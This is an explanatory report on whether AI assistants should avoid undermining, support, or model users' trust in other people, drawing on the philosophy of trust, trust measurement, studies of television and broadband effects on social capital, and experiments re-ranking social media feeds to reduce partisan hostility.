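# Should AI systems model and protect users' trust in other humans?

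## What trust in other people is and what an assistant might owe it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them for code and homework, and also for things they would once have taken to a friend, a doctor or a public office. An assistant used this way can change how much its users trust the other people in their lives, so the companies that build assistants have to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

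A user might tell an assistant that their friends never understand them and ask whether to stop talking to them. The assistant could agree that the user deserves better friends. It could ask what happened, or suggest telling one of the friends what hurt. It could also infer, from this message and fifty earlier ones, that the user confides in one friend about family but in nobody about money, and tailor its answer to that.

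An assistant might have three duties concerning a user's trust in other people. Non-interference is the duty not to weaken warranted trust, which is roughly trust that the other people deserve. Telling the user to drop the friends on the basis of one sentence seems to breach this duty. Active support is more demanding because it requires the assistant to encourage that trust or help repair it. Modelling means estimating whom the user trusts and for what. It differs from the other two because the estimate could help an assistant protect a friendship but could equally help a company keep the user chatting.

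A company can accept one of these duties and reject the others. It could forbid its assistant to judge users' absent friends, which would do much to achieve non-interference without estimating how much users trust anyone. Active support is harder without that estimate, because "talk to your friend" is bad advice if the friend passes everything on to an abusive ex. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already has a written rule on users' real-world ties, so the choice between these duties is a practical one.

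### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Moral philosophers wrote surprisingly little about trust before Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguished it from mere reliance. In Baier's account, to trust people is to depend on their good will. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, only relied on him. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on any concern for them. Depending on people's good will gives them an opening to do harm, so Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

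She then described trust as a relation with three parts, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Other philosophers make the third part an action or a domain, and from here on this report uses the version in which A trusts B in matter C. A person can trust a friend with a secret and not with career advice. This distinction is important in the opening case, where the user reports that the friends fail in one matter, understanding the user, and proposes to cut them off in all matters. An assistant that considered each matter separately might ask whether the user would still call these friends from a hospital.

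What someone is trusted with also limits what they may do. Baier wrote that a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. Someone who confides in a friend trusts her to listen and keep quiet, and usually not to go off and fix the problem. This limit poses a difficulty for an assistant that actively supports users' trust in other people. If a user asks one question about their friends, an answer that defends the friends seems fair. But the user has not put the assistant in charge of their social life, and repeated reminders over the following weeks would overstep as the babysitter did.

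Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) replaces the good will in Baier's account with self-interest. In his account, which he calls encapsulated interest, I trust you when I expect you to treat my interests as part of your own because you want our relationship to continue. This explains how people can trust each other while knowing little about each other's feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives a counterexample in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only to keep them around to daydream about. He wants the relationship to last, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Baier's account also has a problem, since people seem to trust strangers without presuming any good will.

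An assistant doesn't need to settle that dispute. It can use a definition based on what most of these accounts share: trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone in some matter, expecting them to be competent and well-meaning. The other person is trustworthy if they are in fact competent and well-meaning in that matter. People can therefore trust someone who isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust someone who is. Trust is warranted when it matches the other person's trustworthiness.

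Philosophers also use "warranted" for trust that rests on good evidence, even if that evidence turns out to be misleading. The difference matters here because an assistant has only evidence, most of it from the user, so it can reason well about a user's friend and still be wrong about them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argued that trust is worth having only when people place it well. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff too much, and he stole their savings. Parents who trusted the MMR vaccine too little exposed their own and other people's children to measles. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she therefore proposed that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". It is hard to see how anyone who wants assistants to raise trust indiscriminately could answer this argument.

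Placing trust well means judging honesty, reliability, competence and motive. O'Neill pointed out that this is difficult because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. She also observed that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party gives or withholds it. So an assistant that tells a lonely user friendship is good for their health hasn't given them a reason to think a particular friend will keep a secret. It would do better to ask what that friend did the last time someone confided in them.

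Some trust ought to end. Baier noted that conspiracy and exploitation also thrive on trust. By the test she proposed, a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that one party relies on something in the other, such as fear or ignorance, that would weaken if the other knew it was being relied on. Suppose a man counts on his partner never reading the bank statements. An assistant that helps her read them may end her trust in him, but it does not breach non-interference, because her trust was not warranted.

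Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting trouble, in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It deliberately goes beyond what the evidence supports, so an assistant that advised people to trust exactly as far as the record justifies would discourage it. This seems to be the best case for an assistant to actively support trust, though the user bears the risk and so should make the decision.

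The other complication is that people can stop trusting someone without starting to distrust them. The philosopher Karen Jones, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* cite on this point, described a neutral space between trust and distrust. A user could reach it without hearing anything bad about anyone, by bringing every problem to the assistant until they no longer think of asking a friend. Researchers call it displacement when using a technology replaces contact with other people or reliance on them.

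Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected, and thought it often wiser not to test trust until some distrust has appeared. An assistant that modelled users' trust by quizzing them about each friend might damage that trust just by asking. The assistant could avoid this by estimating trust silently, but it would then face Baier's own test of whether the user would still be content to confide in it after learning what it had been working out.

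### Friends, strangers and institutions

The user's problem in the opening case involves particular trust, which is trust in people we know. Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Institutional trust is trust in bodies such as courts, health services, the press or government.

Different kinds of trust sometimes go together, but not always. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) found that 22% of Americans who say most people can be trusted also trust the federal government most of the time, compared with 11% of those who don't say so. But *Trust and social capital* (Algan, 2018) describes British research by John Ermisch and Diego Gambetta, which found that people with strong family ties trusted strangers less than people with weak ones, apparently because they had less contact with strangers. An assistant that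 kept steering users back to their families might therefore do nothing for their trust in anyone else.

Trusting a type of person also differs from trusting a particular member of that group. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cited, 90% of respondents trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. A respondent who trusts doctors in general may still have good reasons to distrust their own.

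### How researchers measure trust

Interviewers have measured generalized trust with much the same question since the early 1960s. Respondents say either that most people can be trusted or that one "can't be too careful" with them. In the United States, the trusting share fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, and Silver and colleagues found 34% again in 2023-24. The wording affects the answers a lot, because a person can think you can't be too careful without thinking badly of anyone. When the alternative was the blunter statement that most people can't be trusted, Pew Research Center (2026) recorded 55% on the trusting side in February 2025 and 46% that November. Dates and survey methods may explain some of the gap between 34% and 55%, but probably not most of it.

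Algan listed other faults in the question. A respondent who answers "careful" may just dislike risk. The phrase may also nudge women and older people towards the cautious answer. This is one reason the OECD, which publishes guidelines on measuring trust, prefers a neutral question with a scale from 0 to 10. The question also doesn't specify who "most people" are or what respondents would be trusting them to do.

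The OECD measures particular trust by asking how far people trust "most people you know personally", on the same scale. This is closer to a user's trust in their friends, but it averages over all of them, so someone with one superb friend and four unreliable ones has no good way to answer. It also leaves out what the friends are being trusted with.

Interviewers measure institutional trust by reading out a list of institutions, such as parliament, the police and the civil service, and asking respondents to score each one. A low score for the government could mean that the respondent thinks it is incompetent, dishonest, or currently run by the wrong party. In 2025, 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, according to Pew figures in the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026). We can't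 tell from this figure whether that level of trust was too low.

Economists have studied trust by watching people act on it with money at stake. In the trust game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, two strangers sit in separate rooms with $10 each. Player A sends some amount M to player B, and the experimenter triples it on the way. B then returns an amount R, which can be zero. The experimenters treated M as a measure of trust and R as a measure of trustworthiness. A ends up with 10 − M + R dollars and B with 10 + 3M − R. If A sends everything, the pair have $40 between them instead of $20. But a player B who cares only about money will return nothing, and a player A who foresees this will send nothing, so two purely selfish players each leave with the $10 they started with. In practice, people often cooperate in anonymous one-off encounters like this.

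That makes the game unusual, since the survey questions measure only trust. But a generous player may send money without expecting any back, so experimenters separate generosity from trust by adding a second game in which the recipient cannot respond. The players are also anonymous strangers who meet only once, unlike old friends.

The games and the surveys partly agree. Algan reported that the survey answer predicted how much people sent in some studies and how much they returned in others. The OECD working paper *Measures of interpersonal trust* presents evidence of a significant correlation between the two kinds of measure, but the correlation is across countries, so it is little help in judging one person's answer. The political scientist Peter Nannestad, whose 2008 review is cited in *Finding Trust in Government*, observed that empirical researchers tend to treat trust as whatever their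 questions or games measure.

Most studies of chatbots and relationships use none of these instruments. Researchers instead record how much time people spend with others, how satisfied they are with their friends, or where they go for advice. These measures may or may not change with trust, since a user can see friends less often and still trust them as much as before.

### Social capital, and who else pays

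Trust can affect people other than the one who trusts and the one trusted, so an assistant may have reason not to leave it entirely to the user. The argument for this comes largely from two American social scientists. The sociologist James Coleman defined trusting as placing resources at someone's disposal, without any legal commitment from them, expecting to benefit. His best-known example was the New York wholesale diamond trade, where merchants handed each other bags of stones to inspect in private, without insurance. This made trading faster and cheaper across the whole market.

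Coleman called such assets social capital, meaning the networks, norms and trust that let people cooperate. He argued that people build too little of it because whoever builds it gets only a small part of the benefit. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the example of neighbours who keep an eye on each other's houses. Crime falls, and even a resident who is always travelling and knows nobody on the street is safer. Putnam blamed television for part of the decline of social capital in America. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already argued that trade depends on some trust, because no contract can cover everything that might happen.

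A user who drops their friends therefore harms people outside the conversation, starting with the friends. An assistant trained only to satisfy the user would ignore that harm. This is a reason to be careful about casually advising users to cut people off, but a poor reason to tell someone to stay in a friendship that is bad for them. Distrust may also be justified. Silver and colleagues found that 21% of Black Americans and 40% of White Americans say most people can be trusted. The gap persists after accounting for income and education, and they pointed to research on the lasting effects of discrimination. Someone who has learned from experience to be careful does not obviously need an assistant to correct them.

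In the same research, 82% of trusting Americans said they would bring in a neighbour's mail or water their plants, compared with 67% of distrusting Americans. Algan finds that across 106 countries, differences in generalized trust are associated with about a fifth of the variation in income per person, and he thinks trust probably causes some of the prosperity. Silver and colleagues were more cautious about the benefits of trust in general, because trust and the good outcomes that accompany it may reinforce each other, and surveys cannot easily show which came first.

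The same difficulty arises with chatbots, because lonely people may seek them out. Experimenters avoid it by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. A later gap too large to be chance can then be attributed to the chatbot. Experimenters often report the gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the chatbot group ends up 2 points lonelier, d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. With bell-shaped scores, this means a randomly chosen chatbot user would be lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user about 56% of the time.

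## Television and broadband: did earlier media reduce trust?

Television and the internet both took up hours that people had spent in other ways, and researchers have argued for decades about whether trust suffered. Putnam made the best-known case against television in a lecture he published in 1995 and then in his book *Bowling Alone* (2000). He argued that Americans had come to trust each other less in large part because television kept them at home in the evenings, away from clubs, meetings and each other's houses.

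### Why heavy viewers trusted less

Putnam started from a gap in trust between generations. Among Americans born in the early 1920s, 50-60% said that most people can be trusted, compared with 25% of those born in the late 1960s, after adjusting for education. People did not seem to become more trusting as they aged, so he concluded that growing up after the Second World War had made later generations less trusting. Television fitted the timing, since barely 10% of American homes had a set in 1950 and 90% had one by 1959. The evidence did not support some rival explanations, such as long working hours. People who worked long hours spent no less time on organisations than others, though they watched almost 30% less television.

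Heavy viewers also differed from other people of the same age, income and education. Putnam compared people who read newspapers a lot and watched little television with people who did the opposite. The readers belonged to 76% more civic organisations and were 55% more trusting. He estimated that the growth in viewing might explain a quarter to a half of the fall in social capital.

That estimate is right only if television caused the whole difference, which a correlation can't show. People who distrust others may choose to watch more television. Someone whose friends have all moved away might watch more and also trust less, without either causing the other. Putnam himself called most of the studies "ambiguous with respect to causality". His comparison of generations has a different weakness, since much besides television changed in America after 1945.

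Putnam's best causal evidence came from Canada, where Tannis MacBeth Williams and colleagues studied three towns around the time television arrived. He reported that people of all ages took less part in social, recreational and community activities afterwards. But with only three towns, anything else that happened in one of them could have affected the result.

### Villages behind mountains

The economist Benjamin Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, used Indonesia's mountains to study whether broadcast media weaken social life. He surveyed about 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Broadcasters there aim mainly at the big cities, so a village with a clear line of sight to a city receives more channels than a nearby village behind a mountain. Because the mountains' location doesn't depend on how villagers feel about each other, better reception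 is a plausible cause if the villages that have it also have a weaker social life.

Olken compared villages only with others in the same district, an area about 33 km across, and adjusted for elevation and distance to towns. He also checked whether villages with good reception had been different to begin with, using data mostly from before private television arrived in 1993. At first, reception was correlated with three of the 24 characteristics he examined. One was whether the village had a social welfare group in 1990, which is worrying in a study of social groups. After he dropped two of the 155 subdistricts, where reception was extremely good or bad, none of those three correlations was statistically significant. The differences in reception were therefore close to random, though probably not completely random.

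With each extra channel, villagers spent 14 more minutes a day watching television or listening to the radio, on top of an average of three hours. Half of the increase was radio, because places with good television signals usually have good radio signals too. Olken could not separate the effects of the two, so his results cover both.

Each extra channel also meant about 7% fewer social groups in villages, which had 179 on average. Adults took part in about 4% fewer types of group over three months. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer work on public facilities declined sharply, while religious groups showed no clear decline. If anything, villagers also visited each other at home less. The number of groups with a shared savings pot, which members take turns to collect, fell by 14%. These groups need trust because a member who has already collected the pot could stop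 paying.

Olken then asked villagers whether they could trust various people or had to be careful in dealing with them.

| Whom the question was about | Share who trusted them | Change per extra channel |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | 25% | −3.6 points |
| People in your neighbourhood | 71% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| People in your village | 52% | −5.3 points |
| The village head | 71% | −4.0 points |
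| The village parliament | 69% | −5.3 points |
| The government | 55% | −3.6 points |
| The president | 53% | −3.3 points |

Each extra channel reduced the share of respondents who trusted people in general by about a seventh, a large effect for 14 minutes a day. The "careful" wording has the fault described earlier, but villagers' behaviour in groups changed in the same direction as their answers. Trust in neighbours, whom most respondents would have known personally, seems to have fallen less than trust in the rest of the village.

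Putnam had also argued that places with less social capital are worse governed. Olken could test this because every village in his survey was building a road with public money. His team attended the meetings where villagers planned the work and questioned the builders, and engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what they should have cost. Attendance at the meetings was about 3% lower for each extra television channel. But about as many people spoke, and they were about as likely to raise corruption or to take serious action over a problem. On average, villages claimed to have spent roughly a quarter more than the engineers estimated, and this gap was, if anything, slightly smaller where reception was better. This difference depended on which villages Olken included, so the safest reading is that corruption did not get worse.

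So villagers trusted their leaders less even though the leaders, by this measure, were no less honest. Olken did not measure whether anyone's trust was warranted, so we can't tell whether broadcasting made people's trust less accurate or only lower. Some villagers may have lost warranted trust, but with a quarter of the money missing, others may have been right to stop trusting the village head.

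Olken checked the results on participation with national surveys from before and after private television. Each extra channel cut the share of people who took part in any group by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 54%. When he used only the differences in reception that the mountains caused, the fall was 8 points. These results support the Java findings, but two details weaken that support. The national losses included religious groups, which had held steady in Java. And when Olken reran the Java analysis with the national surveys' measure of reception, the effects on viewing time and on the number of groups disappeared. He attributed this to the wording, because the national survey asked whether a village could receive a station at all, while his own asked whether the picture was clear enough to watch. He may well be right, which would make the Java survey the stronger evidence,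 and it is also the only one that covers trust.

### Did the internet do the same?

*Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar accident of geography in Britain's telephone network. Engineers laid out the network in the 1930s, when the length of the copper wire between a house and the local exchange didn't affect phone calls. Broadband over the same wire slows with distance, losing about half its speed in the first two kilometres. When broadband took off around 2005, households near an exchange therefore got faster connections for reasons unrelated to how sociable they were.

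The researchers followed nearly 20,000 people for up to two decades. Before 2005, distance from the exchange did not predict changes in how much people took part in organisations. From 2005 to 2017, living 1.8 km closer made people 4.7% less likely to take part in any of the organisations studied, a fall of about 1.3 percentage points from an average of 28%. Participation fell by 19% in political parties (which fewer than 3% of people had taken part in), about 10% in voluntary service groups and about 4% in trade unions, though the evidence for unions is weaker. There was no clear change for professional associations, environmental groups or scout groups.

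Close ties did not measurably weaken. People near an exchange met their friends and talked to their neighbours about as often as before, and they were about as likely to say that most people can be trusted. But the data on these questions end in 2008, before most British adults used social media.

Another reason for caution is that living 1.8 km closer to the exchange raised the share of people with broadband at home by less than one percentage point. Such a small difference would barely change average trust even if broadband substantially reduced trust among the people who got it. It is also smaller than the fall in participation it is supposed to explain. Faster speeds may have led people who already had a connection to stay home more, and Geraci and colleagues warn that many respondents didn't know whether theirs counted as broadband. Even so, the size of the effect on participation is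 hard to take at face value.

An earlier German study by Bauernschuster and colleagues found no significant effect on volunteering or political engagement. The study relied on parts of East Germany where the telephone company had installed glass fibre that turned out to be incompatible with broadband. Geraci and colleagues suggest that the British and German results differ because people did different things online. In 2005, Britons were more likely to use the internet for shopping and private entertainment, and Germans for learning, public affairs and keeping in touch. This is a guess made after seeing results from only two countries. If it is right, the effect of an assistant might also depend on whether people use it to fix spreadsheets or to talk about their marriages.

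Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had already seen the internet's effects change over time. In *Internet paradox* (1998), they followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Heavier users talked less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they used the internet largely to communicate, which usually benefits people.

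The harm mostly did not last. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes a 1998 follow-up survey of the original families, when about half had been online for nearly three years. Of the earlier harms, only higher stress remained. Kraut attributed it to the internet being "just another thing on their to-do list" (quoted in Carnegie Mellon News, 2001). Greater internet use was associated with more depressive symptoms in the first period, but with fewer in the second.

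The same team also recruited 446 people from households that had recently bought a computer or a television. To set up an experiment, they offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers. But within six months 84% of the other half had got online anyway, compared with 94% of those with the offer, so the team had to go back to comparing heavier users with lighter ones. Over the year, heavier users came to see more of their friends and family in person and to trust people slightly more. Extraverts benefited most, while introverts who used the internet heavily tended to become lonelier.

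Kiesler and colleagues thought the early harm might have arisen because few of the participants' friends and relatives were online in 1995 and 1996, so going online could pull participants away from them. As more friends and relatives joined, the internet became a way to reach them. Any harm from AI assistants may not fade in the same way, because a user whose friends all start using ChatGPT has no new way of talking to them. Users might still learn with practice when to ask an assistant and when to ask a person.

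### Lost time, lost occasions and changed beliefs

The simplest way a technology could reduce trust is by taking time away from other activities. In Java, 14 minutes a day adds up to about 21 hours over three months, more than enough to account for the roughly one meeting that the average villager missed. But the harm depends on what people give up. In the second Pittsburgh sample, television was the only home activity that lost time overall as people went online. A study of assistants would therefore need to find out both how long users spent chatting and what they would otherwise have been doing.

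A technology can also deprive people who never use it of shared occasions. If a savings group loses half its members to television, it may close, and the members who don't watch lose it too. Olken found that visits fell most to and from households without a television. Small favours may work the same way. Someone who asks an AI assistant to check a cover letter saves a friend half an hour but loses a reason to ring them. Researchers who survey only the users of assistants would miss the effect on the friend.

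Television could also reduce trust by changing what people believe about others. Heavy viewers tend to overestimate crime and to doubt that other people mean well, which researchers call the mean world effect. Putnam thought that television probably contributed to this pessimism, but critics replied that pessimists may just watch more of it. Olken took the fall in trust as a sign that broadcasting changed attitudes as well as taking up time, but trust could also have fallen because villagers who met less often had fewer chances to find out that others were reliable. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to change what people see while keeping the time they spend the same, as some later experiments on social media feeds do.

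Unlike television, an assistant can answer personal questions. Television shows everyone in a district the same programme, which might make a viewer warier of strangers, but it can't respond when she asks whether her sister is manipulating her. An assistant can, and it may have only her side of the story. Because it can directly affect her trust in people she knows, Javanese villagers' continued trust in their neighbours offers little reassurance about assistants. An assistant could also suggest that she ring her sister, which television can't do.

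Time spent is a poor guide here too. Asking an assistant whether to leave a husband might take five minutes, compared with three hours for an evening of television, but it could replace the conversation in which a friend would have learned that something was wrong.

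## Social media feeds re-ranked to reduce hostility

Experimenters can change which social media posts people see without changing the rest of their day, which is hard to do with television. Several groups have done this to try to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. They built a social value into the software that ranks posts, then measured whether users' feelings changed. A company could do the same with an AI assistant.

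### How a feed ranker works

A feed usually has far more posts available than anyone will read, so software called a ranker puts them in order. For each post, the ranker estimates how likely the user is to react to it in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter, which has since become X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A typical ranker then multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

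score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The posts with the highest scores go at the top.

Suppose a company ranks posts by giving likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like from the user and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post calling the other party's voters idiots has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. The post ranks above the photo even if the user would reply only to object and nobody at the company dislikes those voters.

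Someone who reads this feed for months sees an unrepresentative sample of what other people write. They never see the posts that scored too low, so they could easily conclude that the other party's supporters are nastier than they really are.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had chosen for each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order. The ranker's tweets were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the newest tweets and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the reader's political opponents. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Readers did not prefer the political tweets the ranker had picked, so its choices did not simply match what they would have asked for.

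Ranking by what users said they wanted would have reduced the hostility, but it might also have shown them more tweets they already agreed with. Users reported their reactions to single tweets, so the audit doesn't show whether months of such tweets change anyone's opinion of their opponents.

### Leaving Facebook, or changing the order

Researchers can look for lasting effects by taking people off the platform. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. A second deactivation experiment, before the 2020 election, improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06. These benefits are small, and they are improvements in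 well-being rather than trust. Deactivation also removes hostile posts, friendly posts and time spent scrolling all at once, so these experiments provide little evidence about what a better feed would do.

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) claim that feed algorithms can reduce people's trust in democracy, citing a 2023 systematic review by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues of worldwide evidence on digital media and democracy. But the review covers correlational as well as causal evidence, and the correlations have the same weakness as Putnam's.

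The first experiments on feeds were discouraging. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried showing some users the newest posts first, removing reshared posts, and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched X users between the algorithmic feed and a newest-first one and also found no effect on hostility.

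These results count against the idea that engagement ranking is a main cause of political hostility. However, the changes were blunt, and a newest-first feed can still be full of insults if the user follows accounts that post them.

### Turning a survey scale into a ranking objective

Jia and colleagues targeted the hostile posts directly. A ranker orders posts to maximise some quantity, called its objective, which is usually predicted engagement. The researchers proposed using a measure from social science instead and called the result a societal objective function.

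They started with a scale that political scientists had used in a study of 32,059 people. It covers eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and distrust of people in general. The distrust item is the familiar question of whether most people can be trusted, so generalized trust was part of the objective from the start.

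The scale measures people's attitudes, but a ranker has to score posts, so two of the researchers wrote a codebook and used it to rate 405 political Facebook posts. They gave each post 1 to 3 points for how much it would promote each of the eight attitudes in a reader, for a total of 8 to 24. They then gave the same instructions to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Its totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals, where 1 would mean an identical order. The new ranker placed the posts with the highest totals at the bottom.

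To test it, Jia and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,380 Democrats and Republicans on a mock social media site, where most of them read 60 political posts in about seven minutes. Participants then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People whose feed was re-ranked using human scores were 5 degrees less hostile than people whose feed was ordered by engagement (d = 0.25). A second experiment with 558 people used GPT-4's scores instead and found the same effect size.

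Two of the comparison groups make this result less impressive. A newest-first feed did about as well as the re-ranked one, and people who saw no feed were the least hostile, 8 degrees below the engagement group. The new objective may therefore have only undone part of the damage from reading 60 political posts ranked for engagement.

Another version of the feed blurred hostile posts behind a warning. This did not clearly reduce hostility, and readers saw it as a threat to free speech. They did not object in this way when the site moved or replaced the same posts without telling them. This complicates the case for telling users when software is designed to improve their attitudes.

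The codebook also has a weakness in how it scores support for undemocratic practices. A post got 2 points for name-calling or exaggeration even if it supported nothing undemocratic, and 3 points if it had name-calling, exaggeration and support for undemocratic practices. A politely worded call to ignore an election result did not fit any of the scores. The ranker may therefore have worked partly by detecting rudeness. GPT-4's agreement with the human raters could not reveal this problem because they all followed the same codebook.

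Jia and colleagues measured support for undemocratic practices, which didn't change. They did not measure whether readers became more trusting, although distrust was part of the objective.

### A week of re-ranked feeds on X

Using a mock site for seven minutes is very different from using social media every day. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used the same eight attitudes to re-rank real feeds on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier version appeared as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

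The study did not need X's cooperation because its 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it reached the screen and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before the experiment changed the feeds, hostile posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

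Participants used their feeds as usual for three days. The researchers then altered the feeds for seven days in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day that matched the reader's politics.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with three years or more of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

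Short surveys inside the feed also recorded changes in anger and sadness of about 4 or 5 points out of 100. The final survey found no clear difference in either, so these effects were probably brief. The change in warmth lasted at least a day after the last altered feed, but the study did not measure it beyond that. Participants used X about as much as before, and any effect on how often they liked or reposted posts was too small to detect.

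About three-quarters of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience of X. This makes the results more believable, since people who noticed nothing could hardly have been trying to please the researchers. It is also a concern, because whoever controls the ranking can make users colder towards a group about as easily as warmer, and most users won't notice.

### Favouring posts that both sides approve of

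Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging systems as ones that increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides". The aim is to allow productive conflict, so people can keep disagreeing.

A simple version scores each post by the lower of its two approval ratings. If Democrats give a post 5 out of 5 and Republicans give it 1, its average is 3 but its bridging score is 1. A post that gets 3 from both sides has the same average but a bridging score of 3, so it ranks higher. X uses the same basic idea in Community Notes, its system for choosing which user-written corrections to attach to posts.

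Stray and colleagues tested this ranker and four others in a larger and longer experiment than earlier ones. They followed 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, again with a browser extension. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks effects that would arise less than 5% of the time if the ranker did nothing.

| Ranker | What it did | Hostility between parties | Generalized trust |
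|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | +0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | +0.097* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped in political posts that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.041 |
| Diverse Approval | Swapped in political posts likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | +0.078 |
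| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible news outlets | −0.044* | +0.068 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | +0.062* |

Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the simple rule, did little to reduce hostility. But it relied on a language model's guesses about what the average Democrat and Republican would find valuable, and the researchers did not systematically check those guesses. A ranker that used real approval from both sides might do better.

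Across all five rankers, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Generalized trust rose by 1.7 points out of 100, while people's time on the three sites fell by only about 11 seconds a day. This supports the idea that what people see in media can change their trust, even if they don't spend more time on it.

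This support is weak, however. Trust was a secondary outcome and one of nine survey measures, which made it more likely that at least one would show an effect by chance. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The trust scale also ran from 0 (trusting) to 100 (careful), so the result is a rise in trust only if the researchers reversed the scale before analysis, as they presumably did.

The experiment raised participants' trust in other people without making anyone more trustworthy. If people's usual feeds had made others look worse than they are, the extra trust was probably warranted. But trust rose by about 0.11 standard deviations among participants who were not white, compared with about 0.04 among white participants. Discrimination can reduce trust, so some of the earlier caution among participants who were not white may have been justified.

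### When the hostile post comes from a friend

Reducing hostility can also make people feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments on the same three platforms for six weeks. Such posts fell from about 8% of what people saw to almost nothing. Among the 664 people in the main analysis, symptoms of anxiety and depression increased by 0.15 standard deviations. Loneliness increased by 0.34 in the smaller group that answered those questions both before and after. Hiding a similar share of posts at random did not have this effect on symptoms.

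The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers rather than from big creators and organisations. It was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics and have weaker personal ties. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that users still learn from a friend's toxic post what that friend cares about and is fighting over. Hiding the post spares them some unpleasantness but leaves them knowing less about their friend. Users' beliefs about other people's altruism barely changed.

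This seems at odds with the larger experiment by Stray and colleagues, which found no effect on well-being. One possible explanation is that their ranker for toxic posts only moved them down the page, where users could still find them.

Assistants that summarise messages will face a similar choice. If a user asks for a summary of a family group chat and the assistant leaves out an argument to keep things pleasant, the user might not find out that their brother is upset, and so not ring him.

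### What an assistant could borrow

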